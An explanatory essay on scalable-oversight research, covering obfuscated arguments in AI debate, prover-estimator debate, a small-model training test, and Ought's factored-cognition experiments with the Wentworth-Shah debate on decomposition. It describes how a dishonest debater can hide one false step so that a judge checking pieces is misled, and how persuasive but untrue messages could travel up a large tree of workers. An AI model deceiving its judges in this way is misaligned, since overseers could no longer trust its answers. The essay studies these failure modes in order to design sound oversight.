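Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps, exactly one of which is false. Each step looks 99% likely to be true. A debate follows a single branch down to one step, so if nobody knows where the flaw is, the judge has a 99% chance of ending at a true step. The dishonest debater then wins, although the argument doesn't support its conclusion.

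Checking more steps helps only slowly. Suppose the judge begins by thinking that the argument is as likely to be sound as to contain one false step. If she checks *k* different steps at random and finds nothing wrong, the probability that the argument is sound is

P = 1 / (2 − k/100).

| Steps checked | Probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 52.6% |
| 50 | 66.7% |
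| 90 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 100% |

The judge can't solve this problem by combining the probabilities differently. Under Ought's weakest-link rule, she would accept the argument because no step looks weak. If she multiplied the probabilities instead, she would get 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and reject it. But she would also reject a sound 100-step argument if the debaters were just as unsure about each step.

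Honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano show two partial argument trees for correct answers, each with around 30 claims and less than half of the tree filled in. At the bottom of the tree, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too demanding.

The evidence consists of a handful of trees and debates, with no success rates. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". Other experts might have found some of them, and errors may be unusually easy to hide in physics puzzles.

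### Why a better judge doesn't help

More careful judges would probably have avoided many of the errors in Ought's film-review experiment. In an obfuscated argument, however, the judge reads a true step and correctly accepts it, so training can't improve her verdict. Software can't show her the argument's flaw either, because neither expert can locate it.

A more capable honest debater might find the flaw, but sometimes the search is too hard for anyone. Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but if she could reliably tell which one, and do so again each time the remaining range was split, she could factor the number. Here she could probably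 explain to the judge why her opponent's argument is suspicious, since testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. In physics, her suspicion may rest on having solved many similar problems, which is hard to prove in a debate.

The barrier here is the amount of checking required, because enough judges could check every step and find the false one. That is practical for 100 steps. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version of a computation that people can check may be far too long for an AI system to write out, even when the version the system can check itself is short. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could establish the truth of such an argument by unpacking small parts of it. They concluded that it may be safe to trust only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is small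 or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

Iterated amplification doesn't avoid this labour if the trained model can't answer the questions at the bottom of the tree. Obfuscation is therefore much like a fundamental barrier to factored evaluation, even though unlimited labour would overcome it.

Factored generation could still work even if some long arguments have flaws that can't be found. Someone who wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime can split up the work of running the test without asking about factors. In the debates, both sides already knew or strongly suspected the right answer, and the difficulty was proving it to someone who checks the argument in pieces. However, a model trained by iterated amplification may answer every subquestion, including those it can't answer properly. One participant in the discussion of Barnes and Christiano's post warns that a tree built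 on such subquestions can't always be distinguished from a good one without unpacking the whole tree.

Ought's experiments could neither reveal this problem nor rule it out. The film-review trees had about one to five steps, and judges saw every step. The second expert, who knew the whole review, could usually work out what was wrong with a false claim. The largest tree Ought described from the Pitchfork game never reached a decision. The Most Interesting Branch variant would have the same problem in any tree too large for the honest expert to know which branch contains the flaw.

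### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. An estimator only estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, alone and in combination. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. She gains if the estimator's probabilities for the new subclaims contradict his earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. When the splitting ends, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

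Suppose the prover arranges the 100 steps as ten groups of ten. The estimator says that exactly one group contains a false step, with a 10% chance for each group. The prover picks a group, and he gives each step in it a 1% chance of being the false one. She picks a step, objects that 99% is too low, and the judge checks it. If the step is true, she gains the difference between 100% and 99%. If it is false, she loses 99 points. Since she doesn't know where the flaw is, her average gain at the bottom is

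0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

In ordinary debate, the honest side loses if neither player can find the flaw in an argument. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can admit that he doesn't know and still win, so the prover gains nothing from an argument whose flaw even she can't find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this game can secure a certain minimum average reward against any estimator, provided she can answer all her subquestions and her argument meets a condition called stability. They also prove that for any prover, there is an estimator who needs only moderately more computation than she does and limits her average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. A prover therefore does best by answering correctly. This limit holds even for unstable arguments, so instability can cause a true claim to be rejected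 but doesn't help a dishonest prover.

An argument is stable if a small chance of error in each subclaim can cause only a small chance of error in its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds of the studies found it effective, a quarter of those results would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

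In an argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. A 1% doubt about each step can then add up to certainty that the argument fails, as it does when exactly one unknown step is false. An estimator could therefore give every step of a sound proof a 99% chance and reject the conclusion, while the prover could show only that each estimate was off by one percentage point. The proof would count as stable only if ρ were so large that the prover's guaranteed reward would be tiny. The weakest-link rule makes every long argument unstable in this way. The new game works much better for arguments that combine many independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future versions could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keep the game for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

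The benefit can be large for stable arguments. If each claim splits into ten subclaims, a full tree has 100,000 claims at the bottom after five levels of splitting. If ρ is 4, training needs on the order of 4⁵ (about 1,000) debates to get a useful signal.

However, the proof guarantees correct answers only on average over many questions, not in each debate. It shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the proof's procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so it can't be run. The estimator's computation also grows with q × 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, so in practice the splits would have to be small.

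The main theorem also needed a correction. The original preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others), which led to an error in the proof. Three researchers found the error and became coauthors, and the July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each subclaim instead.

### A first test with small models

Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the game and describe their study, *When Debate Fails*, as its first full empirical test. They used multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of several thousand words. The prover and estimator both started as a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger models checked the claims at the bottom. Training rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities and the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

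Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from its starting model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although training the largest took four days. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even when it was given the whole passage.

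Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't guarantee models will learn to follow them. They call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, which is hard to establish with models that struggle to write a relevant subclaim. They acknowledge that the result doesn't refute the theory. Their trees were shallow, and they never planted a hidden flaw or measured obfuscation, so their experiment has the same gap as Ought's. They propose to test deep trees with hidden flaws only once the players can learn the ordinary game.

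## How much the results say about decomposition

In August 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at splitting up problems and that Ought's programming relay had confirmed it. He thought anyone who had done thinking work at a company with more than a dozen people already knew this. He called his post a rant and warned that it was deliberately one-sided and harsher than his considered view. Rohin Shah and Wei Dai disagreed with him, although Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH.

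### The argument from ordinary companies

Wentworth compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy, in which everyone has a little time and passes most of the work down. He thinks large organisations do badly because clean ways to divide a problem are rare, and because coordinating people is hard once somebody has divided it. A defender of HCH might blame office politics, which well-meaning copies of one person wouldn't have, but Wentworth answered that most bureaucrats are decent people who try to help.

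Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who knows what she wants and a lawyer who knows the law writing a contract together. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better one, and he had seen the same thing with product designers who could program. The owner and the lawyer can talk for as long as they like, so if they still do worse than one person with both kinds of expertise, people who can't talk to each other should do even worse. However, Wentworth is reporting experience rather than measurements. His comparison also assumes that someone with both kinds of expertise is available, but people mostly hire lawyers because they can't find such a person.

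Wentworth accepted that some problems split well, as in assembly lines and competitive markets, and he was much more hopeful about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. But to align AI by decomposition, people would have to split the whole problem, then each of its subproblems, and so on. He argued that the approach fails if there is even one subproblem that nobody can split without missing something crucial.

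Suppose a project contains 200 subproblems, each with an independent 99% chance that it can be split. The chance that all 200 can be split is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 1,000 subproblems, it is about 0.004%. The argument is strong if the project needs every one of those subproblems, but weaker if people can avoid a subproblem that can't be split, for example by choosing a different engineering design. It also applies only to subproblems too large for one worker, since the rest don't need splitting.

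Relay doesn't help estimate the 99%. That would require finding subproblems that every attempt fails to split, and Relay's failures didn't reveal any.

Another participant in the discussion complained that the two sides could trade real-world examples forever. Wentworth answered that existing organisations provide far more evidence than any experiment, at far lower cost. He is probably right about the amount, but companies rarely hide a project's goal from the people working on it, so they provide little evidence about workers who see only a small piece. At most, they show that dividing work is hard even when everybody knows the goal, as Steven Byrnes experienced on engineering teams.

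### Checking his account of Relay

Wentworth described Relay from memory and from what one participant had told him, and several details don't match Ought's write-up.

He recalled turns of five minutes, though he said he wasn't sure of the number, but they lasted ten. The difference matters because players spend the first part of every turn reading. A player who needs four minutes to read has six minutes left to work in a ten-minute turn and only one in a five-minute turn. The total time needed for a job is therefore about 1.7 times the useful working time with ten-minute turns, and five times with five-minute turns.

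He also wrote that when Paul Christiano told him about HCH and the "then-upcoming" experiment in the summer of 2019, he immediately expected it to fail. Relay had ended in November 2018, and Ought had reported its four solved problems by the end of that year, so Wentworth may have been thinking of a different experiment. In a post that LessWrong's topic page *Ought* dates to 25 July 2019, Christiano asked readers to support Ought and described factored evaluation as its main project. The same page dates the Relay write-up to 17 July 2020. If Wentworth meant factored evaluation, he made a real forecast, but Relay didn't test it. If he meant Relay, the result was more than six months old, though he may not have known it.

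The participant said that players spent their turns catching up and repeated each other's work, until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. Wentworth thought this basically matched the write-up. The first part does, since another player described spending entire turns reading. But a lone solver can have succeeded at most three times, because players solved only four problems, and Ought reports that in one of them, Prize Strings, they quickly built on each other's work. Players also came within one digit of the answer to A Scoop of Blancmange after 13 attempts, which suggests that progress was sometimes cumulative.

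If a few players could solve a problem in ten minutes while the others couldn't, then differences in skill explain a good part of Relay's result. We can learn little about decomposition from that part, though this doesn't make Relay a success.

Wentworth had heard, correctly, that Ought was still trying to make decomposition work with better interfaces and some machine learning. In its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session the same month, the ten-person organisation said it was building Elicit on an architecture that supervises how a system reasons instead of the outcome.

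### What Shah predicted before the first game

Shah replied that he had expected the Relay result too, and that it hadn't made him give up on decomposition. He quoted a Facebook comment he had written before anyone had played, predicting that a relay would need more than fifty times as much labour as he would alone to solve a hard Project Euler problem about cubes. He estimated that this would be over 250 hours, or 1,500 players. His intuition was that the relay would never finish unless an expert who could solve the problem within ten minutes happened to join. He added that this intuition must be partly wrong, because he wasn't picturing the clever strategies that players might develop, though he expected those to take a long time.

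He said the number was large because explaining things is hard even between two copies of the same person when only one knows the answer, and much harder between different people.

Under the reading-time model from Relay, an overhead of fifty times is extreme. With ten-minute turns, it requires players to spend 9 minutes and 48 seconds of each turn reading, which leaves twelve seconds for useful work. With the same reading time and thirty-minute turns, the overhead is only about 1.5. This fits another of Shah's remarks, that he would have been significantly more optimistic with thirty-minute turns, even on somewhat harder problems. He made that remark in 2022 and couldn't find an earlier statement of it, so it doesn't count as a prediction.

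Shah was also more hopeful about problems that take one person 45 minutes, because a player should be able to explain the approach to such a problem in under ten minutes. He was unsure how much the relay would slow things down. He thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four, work out the answer from the problem statement, and explain the method to later players, who would then write the program. Wentworth's participant told him a similar story, except that in Shah's version the later players still have work to do.

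Wentworth congratulated Shah on a correct prediction. Hard problems did go unsolved, as Shah had predicted, but Relay was far too small to test his estimate of the overhead. At that overhead, a single problem would have taken about five times as many hours as all 40 problems received together. A five-hour problem that needed only ten times the solo labour would also have gone unsolved.

The prediction is useful because it shows that someone who thought decomposition was promising expected this test to go badly, before he could have adjusted his view to fit the outcome.

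### Bureaucracies and copies of one model

Shah thought the two of them disagreed mainly about how much a human bureaucracy resembles a tree of AI workers. He listed four differences.

The people in a typical bureaucracy don't seem to share its official goals. Wentworth asked why simulated people, or models trained to imitate people, would be any better. Shah answered that he imagines a model with roughly human ability that tries to do its task without wanting the other things humans want. He conceded that training such a model may be the hard part. He added that even copies with human desires would have less politics because they would be identical.

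A second difference is how much work preparation takes. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, so the work grows with the number of people. When one model fills every position, developers only have to do this work once and every copy has the procedure, so they can use a much more elaborate one for the same effort. Shah's impression was that Relay's players could have done significantly better with a procedure designed in advance, though he wasn't highly confident. Wentworth accepted this difference and said that if so much depends on it, it should be more central to proposals like HCH, and testing it on people should be a high priority. He credited some of Ought's work with doing roughly that.

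Shah's third point was about size. If every worker can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of iterated amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) agents. The approximation would probably be poor, but the system could use strategies that no human organisation has. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost anything by supposing that the trend reverses at some enormous size. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if a small group of workers with fifteen minutes each already does slightly better than one of them. Christiano and his co-authors had called this their key assumption, and Ought's experiments did not show that it holds.

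Finally, governments and the public impose rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore. Another participant suggested that safety measures might burden AI systems in the same way, for instance by requiring every worker to keep its reasoning transparent. Shah was unsure whether a transparency rule would cause such problems. He mostly disagreed with a different version of the worry, that developers' feedback on a model's reasoning would be as bad as the rules outsiders impose on bureaucracies. He argued that outsiders give little thought to those rules, whereas developers would presumably think hard about how they give feedback.

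The two men came closest to agreement when each pictured a group of copies of himself. Shah thought such a group would do much better than he could alone, provided the copies had time to learn a procedure and improve it. Wentworth thought a group of his own copies would do fine, mainly because they wouldn't use very many of themselves, and that a small team would do far better than he could alone. But he seems to have pictured people who work together in the ordinary way and know what the project is for, so his agreement about small teams doesn't extend to copies who each see only a small piece of it.

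### Whether shared goals would be enough

Wei Dai objected that real people have different interests and their labour is expensive, while a tree of copies has neither problem. Economists who explain why firms exist, or why markets waste resources, usually assume that the participants want different things. If the participants all wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiency in those theories would disappear. So Wentworth needed a reason to expect a system without conflicting interests to fail the way companies do.

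Wentworth's answer was credit assignment, the problem of working out whose contribution made a result better or worse. He had worked at startups of about twenty people where hardly anybody tried to claim undeserved credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He thinks prices help a group partly by showing what things cost, which people need to know even if they agree on everything.

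Another participant gave an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The residents had spent hours every week negotiating which activities were safe enough. They then agreed that each person could do as they liked, as long as they estimated their own risk and paid the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They trusted each other to report honestly both before and after the change, but setting a price saved them most of the negotiating. Participants in the reading experiment had much the same difficulty deciding whether to hand back unused time.

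Wei Dai didn't think this settled the matter, because HCH has unlimited free labour for working out costs. He asked why shared goals and unlimited labour together still wouldn't be enough. An example in which a price saves people time can only be evidence that working out costs takes too much labour in practice, not that it is impossible in principle.

Wentworth had two arguments that don't depend on how much work decomposition takes. One is that some judgements can't be delegated. A person who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell which adviser can, or which adviser could recommend a good one. He made this argument in another discussion, to someone who agreed that HCH would be inefficient but doubted that it would be incapable. That person replied that more than 99% of the effort in a tree could go into checking, with many teams taking different approaches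 and criticising each other. Wentworth didn't see how the person at the top would know which checks to ask for.

His other argument is that a large tree selects for persuasive messages, whether or not they are true. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores her question and answers that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is compelling, whoever reads it passes it on. In an exponentially large tree, workers will write many such messages, and the most compelling will reach the top, even if nobody means any harm. Shah agreed that this could be a major problem, but he knew of no good real-world evidence that it makes teams worse than individuals. Ought's trees were too small to test whether it does.

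### Tests chosen for what a success would show

In an earlier exchange, somebody asked Shah whether iterated amplification could work even if nobody ever demonstrated it with people, for example by having participants who hadn't read a textbook solve its hardest exercise in short turns. Shah said it could. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve the exercise this way without further tricks, and he didn't think Ought did either, since it had talked about automation and caching from early on.

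He thought Ought had looked for tasks where success would help it argue for safety, rather than tasks where failure would show that factored cognition doesn't work. The textbook exercise is a good example of the first kind. If people with fifteen minutes each could solve it, short pieces of human work, which developers can collect in large numbers, might be enough to train a model on problems that normally take weeks of study. If they couldn't, the likely reasons would include too few people, too little practice and poor software.

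This is an outsider's reading, and in 2022 Shah said his memory of it was shaky. But it fits what Ought wrote at the time. In *What we do and why* (2019), Ought recalled that one of its goals for the first half of 2019 was to reach a point where it could "gather substantial evidence on the feasibility of factored cognition". By its own account, then, it hadn't reached that point when Relay and the Mosaic sessions ended. Stuhlmüller was just as cautious about Mosaic, and so was Goldhaber about Relay.

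### What a failure adds, in numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to express how little such a failure teaches. It says that

odds of a barrier after the result = odds before × P(result | barrier) / P(result | no barrier),

where "barrier" means a barrier of principle.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers that nobody has measured, someone thinks a barrier is 50% likely, or odds of 1 to 1. If there is one, she gives a relay a 98% chance of failing on hard problems. She gives it a 90% chance of failing even if there isn't, because the players are new to the game and have ten minutes each, and each problem gets about seven turns. A failure multiplies her odds by 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, which raises her belief in a barrier from 50% to 52%.

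A success would have multiplied the odds by 0.02 / 0.10, or 0.2, and lowered her belief to 17%, a change of 33 percentage points instead of two. But by her own numbers, there was only a 6% chance of success.

The result depends mostly on how likely the failure was without a barrier. The table keeps the 98% and the starting belief of 50%.

| Chance of failure without a barrier | Belief in a barrier after a failure | Belief in a barrier after a success |
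|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52% | 17% |
| 70% | 58% | 6% |
| 50% | 66% | 4% |
| 20% | 83% | 2% |

Someone who thinks the players had a fair chance should learn more from their failure. To justify the last row of the table, Ought would have needed practised players with plenty of time, and Relay had neither. Shah's prediction is a reason to favour the rows near the top, because he expected the hard problem to go badly even though he didn't believe there was a barrier.

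The results should change a person's starting belief only slightly. With the numbers in the first row, a person who begins at 95%, as Wentworth perhaps did, ends at 95.4%, and one who begins at 10% ends at 10.8%. So Relay should hardly have strengthened Wentworth's view, which has to rest on what he has seen in companies. A developer in a related discussion compared the experiment to stories about group projects at school and wrote that reading about it had shifted their view only very slightly, which seems about right.

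Repeating the experiment with new players and ten-minute turns wouldn't add much either, because the same ordinary causes would affect every relay. Ten more failures would therefore raise the belief by less than ten independent ones, which at a likelihood ratio of 1.09 each would raise it from 50% to 70%.

The four problems that players solved don't count as a success in this calculation. Someone who believes in a barrier thinks that some hard problems can't be split, so she wouldn't be surprised that three players finished Prize Strings. A success would have been a relay that solved something like Shah's five-hour problem. We also learn little from the causes of the failures. A bug or a messy document can stop a relay long before anyone reaches a step that can't be split, so we would expect to find ordinary mistakes whether or not such a step exists.

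### The same calculation for the film reviews

Ought ran the film-review experiment to learn about the viability of iterated amplification, debate and related approaches, according to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*. The most relevant comparison for this aim is between arguments with subclaims (depth 2) and arguments with only quotes (depth 1), and Ought found no significant difference between them.

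We can estimate the chance of such a result here. Suppose that without a barrier, subclaims raise accuracy from 65% to 75%. With 49 trees at each depth, a standard significance test would detect that improvement only about 19% of the time and miss it 81% of the time. If a barrier would cancel the improvement completely, the test would find no significant improvement 97.5% of the time. Ought found no significant improvement, which multiplies the odds of a barrier by 0.975 / 0.81, or 1.2, and raises a 50% belief in a barrier to about 55%. A significant improvement would have lowered that belief to about 12%.

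A larger benefit would have been easier to detect. If subclaims raised accuracy to 85%, the test would detect the improvement about 65% of the time, and finding no difference would bring the belief to 74%. So the experiment is some evidence against one extra level helping a lot, but very little evidence against a moderate benefit.

This calculation is rough. It treats the two depths as separate samples, although they used mostly the same reviews, and it doesn't account for Ought choosing the settings afterwards. It also assumes that a barrier would remove the entire benefit. A barrier might instead affect only claims that depend on tone or scattered evidence, which would make Ought's result even less informative.

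The part of the experiment that worked is more informative. Ten of the eleven claims that the method accepted at depth 2 were true. If judges who see one step couldn't tell good arguments from bad, the chance of a result like this would be about 1 in 30, even after allowing for twenty tries at the settings. Suppose, again for illustration, that judges with modest ability would produce it one time in three. Someone who initially gave a 50% chance that judges who see one step have no ability should now give about 9%. This is the clearest thing the experiment showed about judging in pieces, but it doesn't rule out a barrier in principle, which requires only that some steps be impossible.

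The score also doesn't capture what a single case can show. For the claim about high-school activists, the quotes would have misled even a careful reader. This proves that a step can be impossible to judge correctly within a given limit, whatever the average accuracy, though not that every limit or every tree would fail.

### From ten-minute players to any worker at all

People cite these experiments for different claims. The results support the mildest one fairly well, which is that inexperienced people working in short turns are less efficient than one person working normally. In 25 of Relay's problems, more than five players took a turn, so each problem got at least an hour of work. If Relay had been as efficient as solo work, and solo times were spread evenly between 20 and 90 minutes, players should have finished at least 14 or so of those 25. They finished at most three, since Prize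 Strings took only three turns and so isn't among the 25. Mosaic also took at least six times the solo time for each question. The main doubt is that Ought never timed the same people working alone, and some of them couldn't have solved the problems at all.

The evidence is moderate at best for the stronger claim that people can't solve hard problems this way with any affordable amount of labour. Ought's trees took a lot of labour, and one ran for two months without reaching an answer. But the participants were still inventing their methods, and nobody knows how much less labour they would have needed after a year of practice. The crowds that programmed an online shop needed only about 1.3 times as much labour per behaviour as a programmer working alone, once somebody had divided the work for them. Iterated amplification also doesn't need people to supply most of the labour.

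Wentworth's conclusion depends on the strongest claim, that some necessary subproblem can't be decomposed by any worker. The scores from Ought's experiments are weak evidence about that claim because they come from people with little practice, and people may not be the best at finding ways to split a problem. The developer who compared Relay to school projects also argued that a highly capable AI could search a huge number of arguments for the few that divide into pieces a person can check in one sitting. People dividing work among themselves can't search like that. Nobody knows whether such arguments exist for the questions that matter, and an experiment in which people write all the arguments can't show whether they do.
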